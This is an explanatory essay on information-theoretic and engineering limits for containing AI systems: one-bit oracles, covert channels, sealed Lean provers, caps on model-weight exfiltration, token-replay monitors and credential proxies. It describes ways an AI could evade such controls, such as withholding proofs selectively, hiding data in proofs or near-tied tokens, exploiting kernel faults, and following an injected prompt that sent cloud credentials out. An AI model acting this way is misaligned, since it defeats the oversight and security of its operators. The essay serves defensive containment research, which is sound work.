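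One of their methods for reusing data also suggests a way to get more from an oracle. A long series of answers adds little risk if nearly all of them are the same, because the complete record can take few forms. Suppose an oracle inspects 1,000 batches of a medicine and reports "fine" or "alarm" for each, and people switch it off after the second alarm. The record can take one form with no alarms, 1,000 with one alarm and 499,500 with two, for a total of 500,501. That is about 19 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for 1,000 unrestricted answers. At *ε* = 10<sup>−9</sup> for each complete record, the total risk is at most about one in 2,000. The method is useful for detecting rare faults but doesn't help with design work, where each answer is meant to be unexpected.

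### Guessing secrets and steering machines

The same counting limits what a thief can learn from a short message. A thief with one try at a random four-digit PIN has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it. If an accomplice who knows the PIN can send three bits, the thief receives one of eight possible messages and makes one guess based on it. That guess can be right for at most eight of the 10,000 PINs, so the chance of success is at most eight in 10,000. In general, *b* bits multiply the chance of guessing a secret by at most 2<sup>*b*</sup>.

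This describes the odds before the message arrives. A single bit can confirm a guess if the thief has arranged to receive "yes" only when the PIN is 1234. But that "yes" comes only once in 10,000 times, so the overall chance of theft at most doubles.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related result about machines that steer physical systems. They measure a controller's success by how far it reduces the system's *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about the system's state, in bits. A controller that holds a system in a few chosen states has made it less uncertain, so reducing entropy is a precondition of control, although it is not all that control requires. Their theorem is

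Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> ≤ Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> + *I*(*X*;*C*).

Here Δ*H*<sub>open</sub> is the most entropy the controller could remove acting blindly, *I*(*X*;*C*) is the information it has gathered about the system's state, and Δ*H*<sub>closed</sub> is the entropy it can remove using that information. Each bit it gathers lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy.

In their example, the system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. A lamp in a closed room with a push-button switch outside behaves this way. Pressing the button without looking leaves the lamp's state as uncertain as before. A controller that knows whether the lamp is on has one bit of information and can use it to make sure the lamp ends up off. If the switch had a separate "off" button, the controller could do this without the bit.

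That last case limits the theorem's use for containment, even though the theorem holds for any intelligence. An agent whose controls include the equivalent of an "off" button for something important needs no information to do damage, so withholding information about the outside world, which people have hoped would contain AI, would not stop it. The blind term may also be large, because in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd define it as the most that blind control could achieve from any starting distribution. The theorem also covers only a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) specifies, and a controller that acts, looks again and acts again gathers more information each time.

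For an oracle, the controller is whoever acts on its answer. A *b*-bit answer tells that person at most *b* bits, and so raises the ceiling on their control by at most *b* bits. The bound on disasters has the same shape once it is written in logarithms:

log<sub>2</sub>(chance of disaster) ≤ log<sub>2</sub> *ε* + *b*.

In both formulas, the first term covers what can happen without the information, and the second covers what the information adds. A cap on bits limits only the second term.

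### Channels that nobody meant to provide

This arithmetic counts only the messages that people agreed to receive, so it undercounts if the oracle has another way to send information. Lampson's confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from passing confidential data to the program's owner, shows how hard it is to rule this out.

Even an official channel can leak data. The program in Lampson's account has to send its owner a bill, and the amount can encode part of the customer's data. Lampson thought that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To stop it altogether, he proposed *masking*, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. The customer would calculate the bill from the owner's published terms, and the owner could accept it or refuse the job. He also noted that customers can see when results are bad but generally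 can't tell when their data has leaked.

Masking the covert channels hurts performance more, because the operating system may have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to hide what the program is doing. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that closing the covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", although he thought the other kinds could be closed with little penalty. Better programming would not remove covert channels, which *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes as typically a side effect of trusted software that is functioning properly.

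The US Department of Defense (1985) settled for a compromise in *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of its criteria for judging the security of computers that handle classified information. The guideline classed a covert channel as "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it that fast. It accepted channels of less than one bit per second in most settings, given the cost of narrowing them. It also called for systems to be able, where possible, to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

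These rates may have been reasonable for protecting large files, but they are far too high for an oracle. A channel that carries one bit per second uses up the 30-bit allowance in half a minute, and one that carries a bit every ten seconds uses it up in five minutes. A channel would have to be slower than one bit every 18 days to carry fewer than about 20 bits in a year.

A dedicated oracle is easier to seal than the shared computers that Lampson and the Department of Defense had in mind. People can run it on its own machine, with no other programs there to measure how busy it is, and release every answer at a fixed hour, so that the delay carries no information. The fixed hour is another use of masking, and it is a small inconvenience if the user is willing to wait. A stray signal also does no harm unless something outside picks it up and responds, and laboratory staff have no reason to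 listen for messages in fan noise.

### One well-chosen bit

The harder objection applies even if the channel is narrow. In Schroeder de Witt's version of Lampson's problem, the program and its owner both reason strategically, and the program uses its one bit to reveal the most damaging fact in the customer's data. Schroeder de Witt distinguishes a bound on leakage, which limits how much of the data the owner can recover, from a bound on harm, which limits the damage to the customer. He argues that designers often assume the first implies the second.

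He doesn't claim to be the first to see that the size of a leak can differ from the harm it does. Researchers in *quantitative information flow*, a branch of computer security, already measure leaks by what an attacker gains from them. But they specify in advance what the attacker values, whereas his agents pick out the most harmful fact themselves. The agents can do this without using any bits if both know enough about the world to see which fact matters most.

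By his account, a limit on capacity also limits harm if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it has no reason to prefer the most damaging fact to any other fragment.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge that they would need to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.

The first condition concerns the AI's character, so a limit that relies on this condition depends on what sort of system is inside. The second is hard to establish for two language models trained on much the same text. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which such models coordinated well in games without talking to each other, though some preliminary work suggests that this depends on repeated contact or shared material.

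The third condition is a matter of arithmetic, and it can be severe. A fact that is as likely to be true as false has an entropy of one bit. A diagnosis that one person in a thousand has carries much less, because the answer is nearly always "no":

0.001 × log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 + 0.999 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

The customer would have to limit the channel to less than about a hundredth of a bit per patient. That would prevent the sender from conveying the fact reliably, but the receiver might still learn enough to make a better guess. Schroeder de Witt concludes that protecting such a fact means removing the channel rather than narrowing it.

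None of this contradicts the bound of *Nε*, which already allowed for a sender with perfect knowledge and the worst intentions. What the strategic case shows is that *ε* can be large. Let *ε* now be the exact risk of the most dangerous message when somebody sends it blindly. A sender who knows nothing can send that message every time and cause disaster with probability *ε*. A sender who knows everything cannot do better than *Nε*. The worst that any sender can achieve therefore lies between the two:

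*ε* ≤ worst case ≤ *Nε*.

For a one-bit answer, the upper figure is only twice the lower, so the answer is safe exactly when *ε* is small. Suppose one patient in five has a certain illness, and an outsider who hears "yes" will tell the patient's employer. A "yes" sent blindly exposes a sick patient one time in five, and so does a program that reads the records and says "yes" only when it is true. Anyone who could send "yes" to the outsider could have done the same harm, and counting bits could not have revealed this.

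Two of Schroeder de Witt's conditions can be understood as ways of keeping *ε* small. A "yes" has no effect unless an outsider knows what it refers to, and if real damage takes thousands of records, a short message chosen blindly will rarely cause it. The remaining condition, that the sender isn't strategic, doesn't change *ε* but makes the sender less likely to choose the worst message.

He also argues that more capable agents make the problem worse, because customers pay for planning and an understanding of others, and a system needs the same abilities to use its one bit well. This is true only up to a point for an oracle that answers honest people with one bit, since even perfect knowledge makes its answer at most twice as risky as a blind one. The recipient's capability matters much more, because a clever AI that acts on the answer may be able to do a great deal with a single "yes".

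People can also raise *ε* just by trusting the oracle more. A laboratory may check the oracle's first answers carefully and treat each as one opinion among several, so a bad "yes" would have little effect. After a few hundred good answers, the staff may start acting on new ones without checking. The oracle still sends one bit at a time, but a wrong bit now does much more harm.

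## A theorem prover whose output is checked by machine

A laboratory could safely rely on an oracle's answers if its staff could check each one completely before acting on it, as they often can in mathematics. A *proof assistant*, such as the widely used Lean, is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step.

An AI that searches for proofs is the best candidate for a valuable system that can be contained mostly by a hard limit. It needs no web browser, email account or fresh data, because its owners can load Lean's existing library of mathematics before they seal the machine.

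### How the check works

Suppose somebody wants an AI to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

1. A person writes the statement in Lean, using a definition of "even": a whole number *n* is even if some whole number *k* satisfies *n* = *k* + *k*. Where the proof should go, the person writes the word "sorry", which marks a gap.
2. The AI tries to fill the gap, by any method. A good attempt takes the two even numbers, *a* + *a* and *b* + *b*, and offers *a* + *b* as the number that gives their sum when added to itself.
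3. Lean expands the attempt into elementary steps. Each step applies a basic rule of logic or a theorem that Lean has already checked.
4. A small program called the *kernel* checks every step. If the AI had offered *a* + *b* + 1, the proof would need a step showing that two unequal numbers are equal. No rule permits that, so the kernel rejects the proof.
5. Lean lists the assumptions behind the proof. People reject it if a "sorry" remains or if the AI has added an assumption, since the AI could otherwise assume the very thing it had to prove.

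The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, so it rejects a wrong proof no matter how clever the system that produced it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) therefore recommends using a language model as a "tireless, fallible generator of candidates" whose guesses nobody has to trust.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project that began at Google DeepMind, divides the work this way on a large scale. It contains 7,559 statements in Lean, including 1,642 open conjectures. Human reviewers vet each statement, and any person or AI can then try to prove it.

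### Letting out one bit

In the strictest arrangement, the kernel sits inside the enclosure with the AI. The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a checker that receives the AI's attempted proof, sends out one bit for "proved" or "not proved", and discards the proof itself.

A theorem prover is safer than the two lamps because the AI cannot make the checker output "proved" for a statement that has no proof, whereas it could light either lamp regardless of the truth. As long as people again release every result at a fixed time, the AI can only choose whether to hand over a proof it has found.

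People therefore learn very little from "not proved", because the AI may have failed or may be holding back. The post calls this a potentially fatal obstacle, since an AI could steer people toward different questions and a different plan by withholding selected proofs. People could commit to their questions in advance, or run several AIs on the same problems to catch one that is holding back. But the post concedes that a fixed list of questions may be a severe handicap, and that catching such an AI requires knowing how hard the problems are.

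Discarding the proof also throws away much of its value. Mathematicians learn that a statement is true but not why, and they often want the method more than the result. An engineer learns that a suitable design exists but doesn't get the design.

In principle, people can recover a design without letting the AI choose it. Suppose a school wants a timetable with no clashes, knows that at least one exists, and writes each possible timetable as a string of 1,000 bits. It first asks whether any valid timetable begins with 0. If the AI proves that one does, the first bit is 0, and if it proves that none does, the first bit is 1. The school then fixes that bit and asks about the second in the same way. After 1,000 proven answers, the school has the valid timetable that comes first in numerical order, and the AI has had no choice over any bit.

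The AI can still refuse to answer. If the school gives up at the first refusal, the AI can only choose where to stop, which leaves 1,001 possible outcomes, including a complete timetable. The AI therefore has about ten bits of choice, although the school receives 1,000 bits. The bound on the chance of disaster is still *Nε*, but *N* is 1,001 rather than 2<sup>1,000</sup>.

Proving that no valid timetable begins with 0 may be far harder than producing one that does. To address this, the post proposes an *interactive proof*, in which the checker asks the AI random questions and a false claim almost always fails. In theory, this lets a modest checker verify answers that an ordinary program would take an enormous time to compute, as long as the program would need only limited memory. It is unclear how much extra work the AI would have to do.

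### What AI provers have produced

In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle wrote a Lean proof for a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI autonomously solving an Erdős problem that had no earlier solution in the literature. The proof existed only in Lean, so the paper rewrites it for human readers.

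By August, OpenAI was publishing such results in batches. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives a Lean proof for each result and puts the cost of finding all the solutions at about $2,000.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that they came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given an unreleased model. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

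About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, by OpenAI's count. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that figure in late November. It also reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to prove correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof.

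Anyone with a computer can rerun a Lean check, but checking a manuscript without a Lean proof takes experts' time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant, and that only one had a Lean proof.

AI systems can do more of the formalising. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that turned two papers on Erdős problems into Lean, proving 258 lemmas and theorems with no gaps.

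Withholding a proof is a much bigger problem when there is no public check. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders have little basis for judging the claim.

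Proofs about software may be worth more to paying customers, because a proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. The obstacle has been the expert labour needed to write such proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave this work to an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 and Coq, another proof assistant. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory, and 217 lemmas about the standard libraries of the programming language Rust. Coq's kernel had to accept every proof. The agent worked from existing statements, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI can decide what a program ought to do.

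### Proving the wrong thing

The kernel checks a proof against the statement as written, which may not be what the statement's author meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formal version of a hard conjecture that is easy to prove, or a version of a true one that is false.

*Formal Conjectures* has corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. In at least 83% of these cases, the original wording was accurate but had been translated badly into formal language. In some others, the original problem was incomplete. For example, attempts to formalise one question by Erdős showed that it needed several extra conditions.

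The project guards against such errors by adding simple test statements whose answers people already know. It also runs AI provers on the collection, and people who inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs mostly find faulty statements. This works well if the prover reports everything it finds. But a prover with its own aims could notice a faulty statement, not report it, and use it once people relied on it.

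People can at least prevent the prover from choosing a convenient statement. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its Lean proof used, with only minor technical changes, a statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published.

A correct Lean proof can accompany an incorrect explanation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, but the correct form is (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the argument the user wanted to check was wrong.

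They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves less. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. But anyone who builds on the paper's intermediate steps is relying on text that the kernel never checked.

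Statements about software are also easy to get wrong. If a customer asks only for a program that always returns a list in order, the kernel will accept a correct proof for a program that always returns an empty list. The customer also has to require that the list contain the original items. Even then, the statement doesn't cover the program's running time, which could leak confidential data. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* therefore urges special care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof.

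### Fooling the kernel

In July 2026 people found two faults that could make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Lean (2026) announced on 22 July that Patrick Hulin had found the first with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, so checking a hostile author's file may mean running the author's code. The developers therefore recommend a separate tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest, and the first fault did not affect it.

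The second fault was worse because an attacker could exploit it even when people used comparator, as Lean (2026) confirmed. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. The forum user skybrian quotes the developers' explanation in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*: the kernel had failed to check certain parts of a definition, so an author could put nonsense there and derive a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

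The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, another kernel, written by a different programmer in a different language. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel missed, but it had an unrelated fault, which the proof also exploited. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their fault, and Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of the report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

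Using two kernels protects well against honest mistakes, because a mistaken proof is unlikely to trigger faults in both. It protects less well against a capable adversary, who can look for a fault in each and write one proof that exploits both. Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in a text-handling function that made Lean display a meaningless proof as checked.

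The assurance that a "proved" is true therefore depends on the implementation, although a kernel is far smaller than a browser or an operating system. The one-bit cap is a separate protection. If a fault in the kernel only lets the AI cause a wrong verdict, the cap still holds, but the AI can choose which lamp to light, as in the two-lamp system. If the fault also lets the AI run its own code on the checking machine, the cap holds only if that machine has no other way to send anything out. A sensible builder would therefore connect the checker to the outside only through something as simple as a single lamp.

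### Letting the proof out

Most mathematicians would want to read the proof, but an AI could hide a lot of information in it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that took 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalise. If the AI could choose freely between two variable names on each line, it could hide 1.2 million bits, or 150 kilobytes, in the text, and the kernel would accept the proof whichever names it chose.

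A program could delete the comments and rename the variables, but the AI could still choose which arguments to use and in what order. Asking for the first valid proof in alphabetical order would remove that choice, but finding that proof would usually be hopeless.

A hidden message needs somebody to decode it, and a mathematician reading the proof for its ideas probably won't. Another AI that reads the proof or trains on it is a more plausible recipient. The explanation in ordinary language is also a risk, because it can influence human readers directly and the kernel doesn't check it.

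### Other answers that are easy to check

The same method suits any problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can verify the factors of a large number by multiplying them, and a short program can search a timetable for clashes. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* also includes designing software and hardware to meet a precise specification, and some of that work is very valuable.

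Its examples also include finding weaknesses in software and breaking codes. People can easily check a method of breaking into a bank's computers by trying it on a copy, but the methods that pass are the dangerous ones. Checking an answer keeps people from being deceived about whether it works, but they still have to decide whether they want one that does.

For much other work, nobody can write down a complete test. A computer can check whether a molecule has a certain shape, but doctors need trials to learn whether it cures a disease safely. There is no formal definition of a good reply to a customer's complaint. Most software lacks a complete specification, so programmers rely on tests. An AI that writes a program to pass 500 tests can make that program do anything on inputs the tests don't cover.

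Even in mathematics, a large part of the work is deciding what to prove. A sealed prover that can output only a single bit can settle a conjecture it is given, but it can't propose a better one. If its owners let it write its own conjectures, it can choose what they think about next, and the kernel can't check whether it chose well.

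## Model weights and passwords that must not leave

Some harms are exceptions to step 3 of the argument, which is that a cap loose enough for useful work is also loose enough for serious harm. If a thief has to move far more data than the work produces, a cap can allow the work but slow the theft. And if an agent can do its job without ever holding a secret, its owner can set the cap on that secret at zero.

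A model's *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that anyone who stole them could run the model on their own machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. A company can't recall stolen weights, though it can change a stolen password.

### A file too large to carry out quickly

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The file is then 1 terabyte (TB), or 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. An agent that writes a million tokens a day can send out at most 2.2 megabytes (MB) a day, so to carry out the whole file it would need

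10<sup>12</sup> ÷ (2.2 × 10<sup>6</sup>) ≈ 454,500 days,

or about 1,245 years. Greater intelligence would help it only a little. Even a rougher copy, with four bits per parameter, would take more than 600 years.

But a thief who controls the company's servers can use many agents at once. A million agents, each writing a million tokens a day, could carry 2.2 TB a day and move the file in about 11 hours without any of them writing more than usual. The cap therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the machines that hold the weights. This protection weakens as the company sells more work, because it has to let more text out.

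In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed that AI companies limit how much data their servers can upload, because model weights are such large files. In the extreme case, the limit would stop even attackers who had completely taken over the servers from getting the weights out, while still letting the company sell access to the model.

Anthropic introduced a version of this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its "egress bandwidth controls" restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments that hold the weights. Anthropic described them as preliminary and experimental, though many of its other new security measures followed established practice. It expected to lower the limits until even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very hard to remove the weights undetected. Security systems could block unusual traffic that suggested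 a possible theft. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to learn what data was leaving and why.

Anthropic did not give the rate, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. It also did not intend these measures to stop some attackers, including hackers working for a state that specifically targets the company.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, doesn't mention the bandwidth controls by name, but it promises protections at least as rigorous as the existing ones. The 2025 report had suggested that the weights might eventually have to move to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much such networks would slow its staff, and it planned to run inference systems (the machines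 that run a model to produce replies) in isolated environments "in the near future". A model that serves customers still needs some connection to them, so a limit on that connection would remain useful.

### What the counter has to get right

The division above gives a hard limit only if the counter covers every route the weights could take out. A network cap can't stop somebody from carrying out a copy on a 1 TB drive, which fits in a pocket. Anthropic separately requires its staff to get a second person's approval before they can access the weights.

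The security of the weights may also depend on staff at other companies. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights are no more secure than the companies that provide the computers, and expresses doubt that Anthropic could withstand corporate spies at those companies. According to its 2025 report, Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. That may well reduce the risk, but the cap then depends on engineering at several companies.

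The thief also must not be able to alter the counter. If the counter is a program on a server the thief controls, the thief can make it report any number. A separate device is better, and a slow cable is better still, because no software has to count anything. A link that carries at most one megabit per second takes about 93 days to transfer 1 TB. At roughly four bytes of plain text per token, it can carry the output of 2,700 agents each writing a million tokens a day.

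Counting bytes is also less strict than counting tokens. A million tokens take up about 4 MB as plain text but can convey only 2.2 MB of information. A byte counter has to allow the full 4 MB, and a thief who controls the server could fill it with weights unless something else checks that the traffic is genuine text.

### Replaying the model's replies

A thief can also hide data in ordinary-looking text by choosing among words that fit about equally well, a technique called *steganography*. In 2024, Adam Karvonen described a defence in which a language model flags messages to which it assigns a low probability. A careful thief can get past this by encoding the data in probable words.

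*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes repeating the model's computation instead. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same reply.

1. A machine between the inference server and the customers logs each prompt, reply and seed.
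2. A trusted verification server selects some of these at random, so the thief can't predict which replies it will check.
3. It runs each finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the probabilities at every position, which is typically three to ten times as fast as writing the reply again.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the server should have chosen at each position, and looks for differences.

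Honest servers also produce a few differences, because computers round numbers, so a sum depends slightly on the order in which a chip adds them. If two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. In the experiments, this was possible at about 2% of positions. If one position in 50 allows two tokens and every other position allows only one, a thief can send at most 0.02 bits per token without being detected, compared with 17.6 without the check.

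Rinberg and colleagues counted the tokens their test would accept at each position. This count limits how much information an undetected thief can send by choosing tokens, however it is hidden. They used 500 prompts from real conversations and open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, accepted replies could carry less than 0.5% of the information the thief could otherwise have sent. A theft that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days, and the million agents in the example would need three months instead of 11 hours. If a theft takes years, the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it.

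The 200-fold slowdown is a calculated bound, and nobody tested it by trying to steal a model. It assumes that the verification server and the logs are sound and that the inference server has no covert channel, such as the timing of its replies. The paper also gives different false-alarm rates, below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% later, which is a large difference for a company that handles billions of tokens.

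The check also assumes that the thief has tampered with the server. If the model itself hides data in what it writes, a replay reproduces the hidden message and detects nothing wrong. Rinberg and colleagues don't claim to prevent this. An agent that could read the weights through its tools might therefore leak them and pass every check. The byte cap would still slow the leak, but the agent's owner should keep the weights where its tools can't reach them.

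Turning suspicious tokens into a useful alarm has proved difficult. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried a simple rule based on the 2025 test, which raised an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. On all four models, it missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed and raised false alarms for nearly every honest server. Rinberg and colleagues had left each company to decide how to combine the evidence, so this result is evidence against one simple alarm more than against their bound.

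The new monitor adds up evidence over many replies, much as a gambler's winnings build up over many bets. In a simplified version, suppose that at most 10% of honest replies contain a difference that rounding doesn't easily explain. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 5.5 after a reply that contains such a difference, and by 0.5 after a reply that doesn't. For an honest server, the average multiplier is at most

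0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. If tampering puts such a difference in half the replies, the score grows by a factor of 2.75 every two replies and typically passes 200 after about 11. The guarantee holds only while honest traffic keeps resembling the traffic that people used to set the 10% figure.

In the tests, the full monitor caught thieves who did not know the seed after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. Thieves who knew the seed could hide their data in near-ties. On one model, the monitor caught them in every trial when they sent 0.026 bits per token, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught them within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token.

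At that last rate, the million agents could send out 3.8 gigabytes a day and would need about 260 days to send the whole file, if the monitor kept missing them. But one agent could send a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that slowing the theft of weights does not prevent the theft of small secrets.

Anthropic, whose employee Keri Warr worked on both papers, has since built a prototype that checks whether replies in its live service come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing its internal token traffic, which has revealed one rare, harmless fault.

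### A password the agent never holds

Short secrets need a different kind of limit, which is to keep them out of the agent's sandbox. Online services recognise a customer's programs by credentials such as passwords or API keys, which are long random strings that a program sends with each request. An agent confined to a sandbox cannot copy a key that has never been there, and its chance of guessing a random 256-bit key is about one in 10<sup>77</sup>, however intelligent it is.

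Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read the file containing the colleague's Amazon cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's own defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions, but Claude could not have sent the credentials if it had been unable to open the file.

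An agent often needs to use services that require a key, so a proxy outside the sandbox has to add the key to its requests. The programmer Simon Willison explains how this works in Deno Sandbox, a commercial service that appeared in February 2026:

1. The developer gives the service the real key and lists the addresses that may receive it.
2. Inside the sandbox, the agent finds a meaningless placeholder where the key would normally be.
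3. The agent includes the placeholder in its request.
4. The proxy intercepts the request. If the destination is on the key's list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.

If an agent passes the placeholder to a thief, the thief gets only a useless string. Willison notes that the hosting company Fly has a tool that works the same way. In November, he and the research lab Prime Radiant released three coding-agent sandboxes that can also replace credentials.

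Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a compromise. The user's credentials stay in the password store on the user's computer. The virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs the agent's code, receives a token that grants narrower access and is valid for one session. The agent could leak this token, but anyone who stole it would get less access than the user's credentials provide, and cancelling it would not affect those credentials.

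Even a very intelligent agent cannot extract a key from a sandbox that has never held it, but keeping the key out takes engineering. For example, if an approved service repeats the whole request in an error message, the real key comes back into the sandbox unless the proxy removes it. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox might also take the key from the proxy's memory. The proxy and the sandbox are therefore both part of the trusted computing base.

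### Theft and misuse

Capping outbound data and keeping keys from the agent protect a company from losing an asset. They don't prevent harmful actions the agent has permission to take.

Suppose a key gives access to a company's customer database, and a malicious web page tricks the agent into trying to delete every record. The agent sends the request with its placeholder, and the proxy adds the real key because the database is an approved destination. The database then deletes the records, although the key stays safe. The company might not notice, because the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic warns of the same problem when hostile text tricks an agent into sending data out.

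Keeping the key outside the sandbox still makes misuse easier to limit. Someone who steals a copy of the key can use it from any computer until it is cancelled. If the agent never has a copy, it has to send every request through the proxy, which can record, delay or refuse it. The agent also loses access when the company closes the sandbox. The company can also issue a key that only reads data. Anthropic says that an agent with read-only access to a database can be used far more widely than one that can change a live system. But somebody has to decide which requests are harmless, and keeping the key secret doesn't help with that.

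An agent with a read-only key could still copy the records it reads into its output. A password can be protected by keeping it from the agent, which needs only the access the password gives. An agent that handles complaints, however, has to read the customer's file. A cap on the total data the agent can send out might keep most of a large database from leaving, but it wouldn't stop the agent from revealing one customer's diagnosis.

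Intruders who can't steal a model's weights may still be able to run the model on the company's own servers, without the usual safeguards, and take only what it writes. A 10,000-token program for breaking into a bank, for example, contains at most 22 kilobytes of information. The one-megabit link that would delay the theft of the weights for three months could send that much in about a fifth of a second.

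## Agents that spend money or move machines

Keeping a password out of an agent's sandbox follows a principle that chemical engineers have taught since the 1970s. After a 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether plants needed to hold such large quantities of flammable and toxic material.

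The same principle can limit what an agent does as well as what it knows. An agent with a weak motor can't push hard, and one with a small account balance can't spend much. If these limits hold however intelligent the agent is, they are exceptions to the argument's first premise, that hard limits mostly restrict information.

### Removing a hazard or guarding it

Kletz's approach, *inherently safer design*, removes or shrinks a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* gives the example of building a village on high ground rather than behind a dike by the river. A dike can break, but the high ground protects the village without anyone maintaining it.

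In 1984 a tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked about a hundred tons of methyl isocyanate and killed thousands of people. The plant made this chemical only as a step towards its product, and Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast* points out that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the chemical as fast as it made it, a broken pipe could have spilled only a few kilograms.

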